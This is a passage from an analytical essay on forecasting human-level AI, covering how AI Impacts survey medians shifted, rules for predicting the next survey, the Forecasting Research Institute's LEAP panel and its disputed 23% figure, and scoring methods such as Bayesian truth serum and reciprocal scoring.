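This may be part of what happened after 2022. Before ChatGPT, some researchers knew a lot about large language models and others knew about progress in robotics or mathematics. ChatGPT's popularity and wide press coverage could have spread some of that knowledge through the field. But sharing evidence changes experts' forecasts only if they have different evidence to share. If the two experts at 70% had read the same paper, they would still say 70% after discussing it. Because AI researchers' evidence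 overlaps so much, the drift is probably much smaller than in the example.

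## Predicting the result of the next survey

AI Impacts will eventually publish another median date for HLMI, so anyone can forecast that date and later check their error. Forecasters can use the past rounds to test simple rules, such as predicting the same date as last time, predicting the same number of years until HLMI as last time, or assuming that the date will keep moving at its latest pace.

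| Rule | 2022 round | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 2061 (2 years too late) | 2059 (12 too late) | 2047 (5 too late) |
| Same horizon | 2067 (8 too late) | 2060 (13 too late) | 2048 (6 too late) |
| Continue the last trend | – | about 2059 (12 too late) | 2035 (7 too early) |
| Published date | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

Repeating the last date worked best in every round, though in 2023 it only tied with the trend rule. Its average miss was about six years, compared with nine for repeating the horizon. The trend rule needs two earlier rounds, so there are only two cases to judge it by. It missed the 2023 drop because the date had hardly moved in the six years before, and then it predicted another 12-year drop when the real one was 5. (Using 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 round changes each miss by a year at most.)

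Adjusting the last date only for the time that has passed, as in the previous section, predicts the next survey's date less well than repeating the last date. This is because the adjustment always makes the date later, and the published date has moved earlier every time.

The rules do no better with FAOL. Repeating the date missed by 26, 48 and 18 years, and repeating the horizon missed by 20, 49 and 19 years. The trend rule missed by more than 50 years in 2023, because the FAOL date had been getting later until then. It missed by 30 years in 2024.

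If AI Impacts ran a fifth round in December 2026, the three rules would predict HLMI dates of 2042, 2044 and about 2033. The first two rules have been too late every time and the trend rule was too early in its latest test, so a date in the late 2030s seems a reasonable guess. But three results are very little evidence, and a miss of ten years would not be surprising.

### Where the trend would lead

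Between 2016 and 2024 the HLMI horizon fell from 45 years to 18, or about 3.4 years for each year that passed. At that pace the remaining 18 years would be gone in

18 / (27/8) ≈ 5.3 years

which means that the median date would meet the present in early 2030.

This crossing point has moved a lot. The same calculation after the 2022 round would have given 2050, because the horizon had shrunk by only eight years in the previous six years. After the 2023 round it would have given 2031. A line through only the last two rounds reaches zero in mid-2028. The same procedure gives about 2037 for FAOL, although full automation can't logically come after HLMI.

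A constant percentage decline is a reasonable alternative to a straight line. The horizon fell by a quarter between the last two rounds. If it keeps falling by a quarter every fourteen months, it would never reach zero, and researchers in early 2030 would still put HLMI about five years away.

All of these are calculations about what researchers will answer. A forecast of AI itself requires at least two more premises. The first is that the answers will keep moving in a straight line. The second is that they will be about right when the line reaches the present, so that when researchers give even odds that HLMI is already here, machines really are close to it. A shrinking horizon isn't enough, because researchers could come to believe that HLMI is three years away and go on believing it for twenty years, or machines could reach HLMI while the typical answer is still "ten years".

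The extrapolation to 2030 also conflicts with the answers it is based on. The median date from the December 2024 respondents was 2042. Someone who thinks the trend will continue and reach the correct date has to believe that these researchers' estimate was about twelve years too late. That could be correct, but it would need evidence other than the trend.

### What moved the answers

The median date has moved 19 years earlier, and 12 of those years came between the middle of 2022 and October 2023. During this period, which AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months", OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023.

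The obvious explanation for the drop is that these models surprised researchers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives this explanation. It notes that in 2022 researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but a year later they said 2025.

The changes in forecasts for individual tasks and jobs fit this reading. According to AI Impacts, the expected time until AI could write a New York Times bestseller fell by more than half, which put the date around 2030, and the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved a quarter of a century earlier. The date for truck drivers barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the models changed people's minds, since chatbots had demonstrated that they could write prose and code but had provided no evidence about driving. General excitement about AI would probably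 have moved the date for truck drivers too. The comparison is imperfect because researchers already expected self-driving trucks fairly soon, which left less room for an earlier date.

Other groups' forecasts also moved earlier. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave considerably earlier dates for AGI in 2023 than in 2022. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in 2020 was that AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026, the median date was 2033. The membership of these groups didn't change in step with ESPAI's, so a change in who answered ESPAI can't fully explain the shift. But they follow much of the same news, so we can't tell from their agreement whether they reacted to the models themselves or to what everyone was writing about them.

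ESPAI can't settle this, because it has only one measurement from before the fourteen months and one from after. Anything that happened in between could be the cause, including the open letters and the talk of regulation. AI Impacts would have needed answers from just before and just after a release.

A different survey came close to doing this by accident. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a questionnaire about AI progress that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. During that period OpenAI announced o3, a model with unusually strong results in mathematics and programming, so the organizers could compare forecasts from before and after the announcement. People who answer early may still differ from people who answer late, but there are far fewer other possible explanations for a change in forecasts over a few weeks than over fourteen months.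 The 2024 round of ESPAI also took place in December 2024. If some of its replies came in after the announcement, AI Impacts could make the same comparison with a much larger sample.

### Forecasters who changed direction

Expert forecasts can move later as well as earlier. The ESPAI date has moved earlier in every round, but individual forecasters who publish their dates more often have changed direction twice since the start of 2025.

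*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, collects the forecasts of 15 forecasters, most of them individuals, who have each published more than one date. The target is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, which is somewhat easier than HLMI. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the Metaculus community, while only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

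The tracker has weaknesses. FutureSearch chose which forecasters to include, admits that some forecasters use a rather different definition, and rounds the forecasts to four points in time. But 80,000 Hours confirms that timelines lengthened on Metaculus, where the median rose by two years in the year to February 2026.

The best-documented case is the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that by publication, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. By January 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for automating the work of the best programmers was late 2029, and coauthor Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

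AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. An outsider trying to predict the group's next date would have had to guess how the group would change its model, as well as how AI would progress.

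In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave mid-2028 and Lifland mid-2030 for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason was a measure by the research group METR of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months and now thought it was doubling every four. Impressed by a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length AI would have to reach from three years of human work to one. FutureSearch's date moved from 2032 to 2031.

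In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier. But in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. With such AI, a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest date in the group, had previously given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

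The reason was a METR report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind the latest wave of alarm, but notes that Anthropic had redacted the most important data. It also describes the people raising the alarm as a small world, so a dozen of them changing their views together is much weaker evidence than a dozen independent judgments.

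Some of these shifts are easier to interpret as probabilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A consistent forecaster at 15% has at most an even chance of ever reaching 30%, so this change is substantial but not unusual.

The reversals suggest that the trend rule could fail for ESPAI. If AI Impacts had run a round in late 2025, the date might well have stayed the same or moved later. But most ESPAI respondents follow timelines much less closely than these forecasters and may react to different things. We don't know how quickly a change in the forecasters' views spreads to the thousands of researchers AI Impacts invites, if at all.

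### Whether a predictable survey is a reason to move now

It may seem that a researcher who feels sure the next survey will give an earlier date should adopt that date today. Carlsmith makes that case for one's own beliefs in a 2023 essay, and FutureSearch draws the same lesson from its tracker, treating a hunch about the next update as a reason to update now.

For the researcher's own beliefs the argument is sound. Say that the researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2042 and is 80% sure that the next two years will bring models impressive enough to raise this to 45%. Otherwise it will fall to 20%. The expected later probability is

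0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%

so 30% can't be right if these reactions are right.

Carlsmith's argument shows that the researcher's present belief and planned reactions are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. The researcher could go up to 40% now. But they could also decide that 45% would be an overreaction to models they fully expected, and that 32.5% would be more sensible. The average would then be 30% again, and they wouldn't have to change their current estimate. They have to look at the evidence to choose between these options.

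thezvi makes a similar complaint about the reactions to the METR report. Many of them, writes thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, look like people correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. What had people expected METR to find? This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected roughly what METR found. Lifland and colleagues, however, call the acceleration very unexpected. If they had really thought it unlikely, a large move was the correct response.

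The martingale rule covers only one person's beliefs, so it doesn't apply to predictions about how other people's beliefs will change. Whether the researcher should follow the survey depends on why its date is going to move.

One possible reason is that most researchers are slow to take in public evidence. The date moved 12 years earlier in one fourteen-month interval and 5 in the next. If researchers are still catching up with the same evidence, and each step is 5/12 of the one before, all the remaining steps add up to

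5 × (5/12) / (1 − 5/12) ≈ 3.6 years

and the date would settle around 2038. Someone who trusts the researchers' judgment once they have caught up should then say 2038 now, without waiting for the surveys to get there. Two steps are of course a thin basis for any such curve, and it leaves out everything AI has done since December 2024.

The date could also move in the next survey because researchers follow fashion, or because newcomers to the field are more optimistic. If the cause is fashion, the predictable part of the move is not evidence about AI, and an outsider has no reason to adopt it. Newcomers might know something that older researchers don't, or they might have joined because they were enthusiastic.

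Or the researchers may be about to see new evidence, such as models that companies haven't released yet. An outsider who expects those models to be strong should already have taken that into account. The outsider will learn only from the part of the survey result they did not predict. If they expected the date to move from 2042 to 2036 and it does, they have learned very little about AI. If it stays at 2042, they should wonder whether progress is slower than they thought, or whether they misjudged the researchers.

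A forecast of the next survey's result can usefully prompt readers to ask what evidence other people have not yet taken into account, but it gives them no reason to adopt the predicted date.

### Feedback from published results

Respondents may have read the last survey, which further complicates predicting the next one. AI Impacts reports that its 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The survey invitations link to past results, and some respondents have taken part before.

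The press mostly reports the HLMI date. In its headline about the 2023 survey, for example, VentureBeat gave AI a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks "in 20 years", though the survey's figure was 24. Adamczewski found that academic papers also favor HLMI. A researcher who vaguely remembers that "experts say about 20 years" may well start from that number when AI Impacts asks for a date.

If people lean on the last published date, the series will change more slowly than opinion does. Suppose that each answer is 80% the respondent's own view and 20% the date from the last round, and treat the group as one person. To produce the published 2047 in 2023, when the last date was 2059, the group's own view would have had to be

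(2047 − 0.2 × 2059) / 0.8 = 2044

By the same calculation, the 2024 result would have been about 2041 instead of the published 2042. This feedback makes the next result easier to predict, because part of each round's change is delayed until the next. With a weight of 20%, the feedback hides only a few years of change.

Readers could also be influenced by the direction of change in the forecasts instead of the date itself. Anyone who has seen several headlines about experts bringing their forecasts forward may conclude that the safe answer is an earlier date than last time. The forecast date would then move earlier faster, and it could keep moving for a while without new evidence about AI.

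Comparing HLMI with FAOL gives a rough test of feedback, since far fewer people have heard the FAOL date. If feedback were driving the changes, the two should have moved quite differently, but their horizons shrank by the same proportion in 2023 and by similar proportions in 2024 (25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL). So feedback probably isn't a major cause of the recent shift, although respondents who remember the HLMI headline could let it influence their answers about FAOL.

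AI Impacts could directly test, at almost no cost, how publicity about past results affects researchers' forecasts. In the next round, it could link to past results in half of the invitations and compare the dates from the two groups. Many researchers in both groups would already know the old results, so the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder and probably understate the effect of all the publicity.

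## Forecasting what a panel of experts will later say

LEAP's organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute plan to settle some questions by a later vote of the panel. Some forecasts can be checked by counting, such as how many ride-hailing trips driverless cars provide in the United States in 2030, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether AI has reached human level.

Intersubjective resolution means settling a forecasting question by what a named group of people says rather than by a measured fact. It lets the institute score forecasts. Without scores, the institute couldn't identify or reward accurate forecasters, and respondents would lose nothing by giving careless answers.

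### How LEAP works

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one LEAP survey: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes surveys held about once a month, in which participants receive five or six questions with background data and rules for settling each one, and explain each forecast in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

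The institute invited prominent people, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. It found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Weighting these groups properly barely changed the main results.

Where possible, the institute settles questions with published data. If the data don't exist when a question is due, it plans to ask the panel for a best estimate of the true figure. For questions with no true figure, it plans to score people's answers against one another. The terminology is a little confusing. The LEAP paper lists a 2030 vote on AI progress under "ground truth" because respondents are forecasting the vote itself, and according to a footnote, no question in the first three surveys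 uses intersubjective resolution. But one of the paper's authors later defended the question as an appeal to intersubjective resolution.

The institute can also ask for an opinion without scoring it. In 2025 it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. It told respondents that it would never settle the question, and it offered prizes only for explanations.

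The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of asking the same question nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. But 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. With so many large moves in both directions, a lot of this movement may well be noise.

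### The 2026 question about AGI

In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It also asked in what year this would happen, if it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
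- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with 2047 as the middle year.

These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches

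0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

which is halfway between the experts' answers for 2050 and 2065, so around 2057 or 2058. (This is approximate, because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.) A reader who compares 2050 with the median date from another survey is therefore comparing a conditional date with an unconditional one.

The heading of the institute's own summary gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI but omits the vote and the condition, so both are easy to miss. A footnote defines AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a harder standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

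The year of the vote can also differ from the year AGI arrives. If a qualifying system appears in 2045 and the panel takes three years to accept it, the correct answer is 2048. If companies and newspapers convince most panelists too early that AGI has arrived, the correct answer could be 2042. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so few respondents can expect a prize for being right about 2050. The ability to reward accuracy is therefore a much weaker argument for using a vote here than for a question that resolves in 2030.

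The AGI in LEAP's question is a considerably easier target than HLMI, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet ESPAI's respondents put HLMI at 2042, earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave for a vote recognizing AGI. Differences in who answered and how they read the questions must have affected the forecasts more than the difference in difficulty did, unless LEAP's experts expect their colleagues to be very slow to agree that AGI has arrived.

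### The dispute over a 23% chance of rapid progress

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. With moderate progress, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that would take that person up to five days. With rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months.

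The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for actual progress. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The first version of the paper, released on 10 November 2025, reported the 23% as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement on a discussion forum also reported it as a probability, but left out "most closely".

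Within days, forum member Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* survey (2025). Bouchard first complained that even the slow scenario seemed to describe something close to AGI, so respondents who expected less had no lower option. One of the survey paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers such cases, but agreed that the paper should have included those words when it reported the result.

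On 20 November, Bouchard added a more basic objection, that the 23% was not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario would answer "30%", and so would someone who is 99% sure. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where predicting that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving him a 55% chance of winning. His chance might be 70% or 90%.

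titotal, a blogger, took up the argument and persuaded the institute. By 2 December, the paper instead reported that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected its forum announcement.

The institute changed how it described the result but defended the question. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct forecast of "rapid progress" would be hard to score. A forecast of a vote can be scored against the result. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, also argued that the institute trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. Suppose Bob is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens. His own opinion is uninformative, but his estimate of what his colleagues will say may still be useful, and the institute can reward him if it is accurate.

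titotal replied that one number can't reveal both what a person thinks about AI and what they think about the panel. A respondent may answer 50% because they think rapid progress is an even bet and trust the panel to recognize it, or because they think the panelists will answer at random. Karger's argument is a good reason to ask Bob about his colleagues, but it doesn't justify reporting his answer as his own view of AI.

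The institute also pointed out, fairly, that this was one of 18 questions and that each of its main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Critics of the 23% figure have not shown that experts expect rapid progress, and the results on electricity use and driverless cars don't depend on that figure. But few of the other questions are about AI progress as a whole, so journalists were likely to quote this one.

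We can't know how many respondents answered the question as written. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having misread it, and the scenario descriptions are three pages long, so it is easy to forget the question while reading them. The institute had to discard another early question, on AI in schools, because respondents interpreted it in opposite ways. The public expected less progress than experts did on most questions, but gave a higher average for the rapid scenario, 26%. People with no clear view may have divided 100% fairly evenly among the three options.

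### From a predicted vote to a probability

The gap between a forecast of AI and a forecast of the panel can be written as a formula. Let

- p be the chance that progress is rapid
- h be the chance that the panel says so if it is
- f be the chance that the panel says so if it isn't.

The chance m that the panel says "rapid" is then

m = ph + (1 − p)f

titotal's example has a respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, thinks the panel would recognize it 90% of the time, and thinks the panel would wrongly announce it 20% of the time:

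m = 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

The respondent should answer 36%, although they believe that rapid progress has only a 23% chance. Even if the panel didn't lean toward "rapid" and made mistakes 10% of the time in either direction, the answer would still be 28%, because slower progress is more likely, so the panel would mistake it for rapid progress more often than the reverse.

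The same formula works for the question the institute actually asked, which was about the share of panelists. Here h is the share who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, f is the share who would choose it otherwise, and m is the expected share.

To get from the reported answer back to the belief about AI, we solve for p:

p = (m − f) / (h − f)

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is true (h) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is false (f) | Belief in rapid progress (p) behind an answer of 23% |
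|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

An answer of 23% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely or from someone who gives it a 40% chance. The answer equals the respondent's own probability of rapid progress only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right, or expect its two kinds of error (missing rapid progress and reporting it when it didn't happen) to cancel out. The institute didn't ask respondents how common they expected each error to be, so nobody can convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress.

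The AGI question of 2026 is better in one respect, since it asks for the probability of a majority and not for a share. But the formula still applies. If a respondent thinks the panel's majority will be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, an answer of 80% corresponds to a belief of

(0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 87.5%

that AGI will exist before 2100. An unreliable panel pulls high probabilities down and low ones up.

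titotal proposes asking for the missing numbers. Respondents would give their own probability for each scenario, then estimate what share of the panel would agree with them if it came true. The institute could score the estimates about the panel in 2030. It still couldn't score the respondents' own probabilities, but readers would at least know what they were.

Even with all three numbers, the formula assumes that progress either is or isn't rapid, regardless of what the panel thinks. The institute uses a vote because people may disagree about whether it is. If "rapid" means only what informed people would call rapid, p is hard to define, and there may be no probability to estimate other than that of the vote's outcome.

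### Why the best answer depends on the scoring rule

If the outcome could be either of two very different vote shares, a respondent has to decide which single number to give. In titotal's example with a 57-person panel, a respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which case 49 panelists will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance of slower progress, in which case 13 will.

Under squared-error scoring, which LEAP uses for such questions, the best answer is the average:

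0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37%

Absolute-error scoring penalizes a forecast by the size of its miss, so the best forecast is the median. The lower outcome, 13 panelists (23%), has a 77% chance, so it is the median.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 panelists | 298 | 8.3 |
| 21.3 panelists | 230 | 12.8 |

titotal gives slightly different results, 20 panelists (35%) and 11 panelists (20%). These don't follow from outcomes of 49 and 13, but they do fit outcomes of 51 and 11, which are 90% and 20% of 57. titotal probably did the calculation with those numbers and then wrote down the wrong ones. The correction doesn't affect the argument, since the two scoring rules still call for very different answers from the same beliefs.

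Scoring also resolves a puzzle that Bouchard raised. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought a person who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer "100%", and a person who gives it 49% should answer "0%". That is right if answers are scored by absolute error, but under squared error both people should simply give their probability of an eruption. This is the best case for the institute's original wording, but it requires that volcanologists all agree and are right, and that respondents know how squared error works. AI experts are unlikely to agree so closely on whether progress was rapid, and few people will work out the best response to a scoring rule during a 44-minute survey.

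### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes described the main danger of scoring people against one another. He compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average preference. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same, so the winning faces could be ones that nobody finds especially pretty.

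Something similar would happen if the institute paid panelists in 2030 to vote with the majority. Once everyone expected "moderate" to win, a panelist who privately thought progress had been rapid would lose money by saying so. LEAP's design is less circular. The 2025 forecasters are predicting a vote held years later, and the voters gain little by matching the old forecasts. A panelist who voted to make their own forecast come true would move the share by only 0.3 points, since theirs is one vote among 339. The institute also plans to reward honesty in the vote itself, and several methods exist for this.

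In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Part of each person's score is

log(actual share who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

so people gain by giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group expected. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the others.

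Experts benefit from answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence about other people's. Suppose that AI either can or can't yet do the work in the AGI definition, and that both are equally likely. If it can, the evidence has convinced 40% of experts. If it can't, misleading evidence has still convinced 10%. By Bayes' rule, a convinced expert should be 80% sure that AI can do the work, and should expect 34% of colleagues to be convinced. An unconvinced expert should be 40% sure that it can, and should expect 22% of colleagues to be convinced.

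| | If AI can do the work | If AI can't |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who answer "yes" | 40% | 10% |
| Average prediction of that share | 27% | 23% |

With natural logarithms, a convinced expert can expect an average score of about 0.17 for answering "yes" and −0.12 for answering "no". An unconvinced expert can expect about −0.33 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no". Both do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect the others to be honest too.

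One weakness of Prelec's method is that honest answers may no longer earn the best score if everyone expects the others to answer strategically. His proof also assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen. And because the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, panelists who have all been misled by the same report about a new model will honestly give the wrong answer.

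Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to find correct answers in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say "yes" and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say "yes". So nearly everyone predicts a large "yes" vote, the actual vote is smaller, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. In the table above, a majority vote always gives "no", but the surprisingly popular answer is right in both cases.

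The rule depends on a minority that knows more than the majority. It fails when a false belief is rare but slightly more common than people think. If 5% of people believe that the Moon landings were faked, and people on average predict that 2% do, the surprisingly popular answer is that they were faked.

Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and score each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast. If both groups are careful and well informed, a forecaster can best predict the other group's median by working out the answer to the question. In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, forecasters scored this way were more accurate than those offered no reward for accuracy. The LEAP paper lists reciprocal scoring among the methods the institute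 may use.

Reciprocal scoring works less well for people with unusual information. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has tested an unreleased model and gives AGI a 90% chance within three years, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen the model, to say 40%. The engineer scores best by answering 40%. An expert panel is partly meant to collect such information, but reciprocal scoring rewards the engineer for leaving it out. The method also can't correct an error that both groups share.

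### When experts disagree about whether AGI already exists

A panel's vote is most useful if the experts mostly agree by the time they vote. In the autumn of 2026, AI researchers did not agree about AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought that "we're there", but neither he nor Huang gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

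Existing tests don't settle the matter, because two experts could accept the same results and still disagree about which ones count. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

A few weeks later, from 1 to 9 October, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, 23 (22.3%) answered that AGI already exists. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Just over half of the researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

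This is a weak sample. Anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI could qualify, even if the paper was not peer reviewed. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same poll, gives a response rate. Even if the 103 people were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%. The poll is good evidence that researchers disagree about whether AGI exists, but not that 22% of the field thinks it does.

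The 22% is the share of respondents who said that AGI exists, not the probability that it does. Under a majority rule like LEAP's, this group's answer would be a clear "no", but the other answers suggest that this might soon change. Another 25 people expected AGI within two years and another 20 in three to five years. If nobody changed their mind and everyone's forecast came true by their own standards, the share saying that AGI exists would rise to 47% by October 2028 and 66% by October 2031. It would pass 50% between those dates, about twenty years earlier than the median year that LEAP's experts gave for their own panel. The gap shows how much the date of a vote can depend on the definition and the voters. It doesn't show that either group is wrong about AI, because Cybernews used an easier definition, asked different people and ran its poll after the release of Astra.

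The surprisingly popular rule could give either answer here. If the researchers had predicted that 15% of their colleagues would say AGI exists, the actual 22% would make "it exists" the surprisingly popular answer. If the recent announcements had led them to predict 30%, the answer would be "it doesn't". Reciprocal scoring would probably hide the disagreement, since people on both sides would know that most researchers say AGI doesn't exist and would move their estimates toward the majority view.

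These methods also assume that people disagree because they have different evidence about the same fact. Some of the 23 may know of abilities that the other 80 have not seen, but others may have seen the same systems and have a lower standard for "well-trained person". Rewarding honesty would get both groups to report what they believe, but they would still be answering different questions.

People already disagree about how capable the AI in LEAP's slow-progress scenario is. Bouchard read the scenario as something close to AGI, whereas some respondents told the institute that AI had already reached the scenario's level in 2025. If people disagree this much about a scenario that takes several paragraphs to describe, giving panelists a shared definition of AGI won't be enough to make them agree on whether it has been met. The institute's definition is stricter than Cybernews's, but nobody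 has a test that covers every non-physical occupation, so panelists will mostly have to judge for themselves whether AI meets it.

Before each vote, the institute could ask panelists which occupations current systems can handle, at what cost and how reliably. It could then check some of those answers by testing the systems on real work. If panelists gave similar answers but voted differently on AGI, the institute would know that they were defining the term differently.

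## How accurate the surveys have been

Nobody can yet check forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) against the event. But ESPAI and LEAP also ask about narrower milestones, such as winning at poker or solving famous problems in mathematics, and AI has achieved many of them. By early 2023, the experts' dates for such milestones had been too early almost as often as too late. Since then, the dates have mostly been too late, by decades in mathematics.

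### What makes a dated forecast accurate

Suppose a researcher in 2016 gives a task an even chance of being feasible by 2050, and AI does it in 2026. The date looks 24 years out, but the researcher never ruled out 2026. If they thought the chance was the same every year, they gave the task a chance of

1 − 2^(−10/34) ≈ 18%

within ten years, and things with an 18% chance happen fairly often. If 2050 had passed without the task, that wouldn't have refuted the forecast either, because the researcher gave that outcome a 50% chance. One event counts heavily against a median date only if the whole forecast gave that event almost no chance.

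A single event can still change how much we should trust one forecaster relative to another. If one forecaster gave the event a 20% chance, the other gave it 4%, and the event happens, the odds in favor of the first forecaster increase by a factor of five.

With many events, we can test calibration: about a tenth should arrive by their 10% dates and half by their 50% dates. That isn't enough to make the forecasts useful, though. Someone who knows that about a third of milestones arrive within seven years could give every milestone 33% and be well calibrated without knowing anything about poker or laundry. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

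(p − o)²

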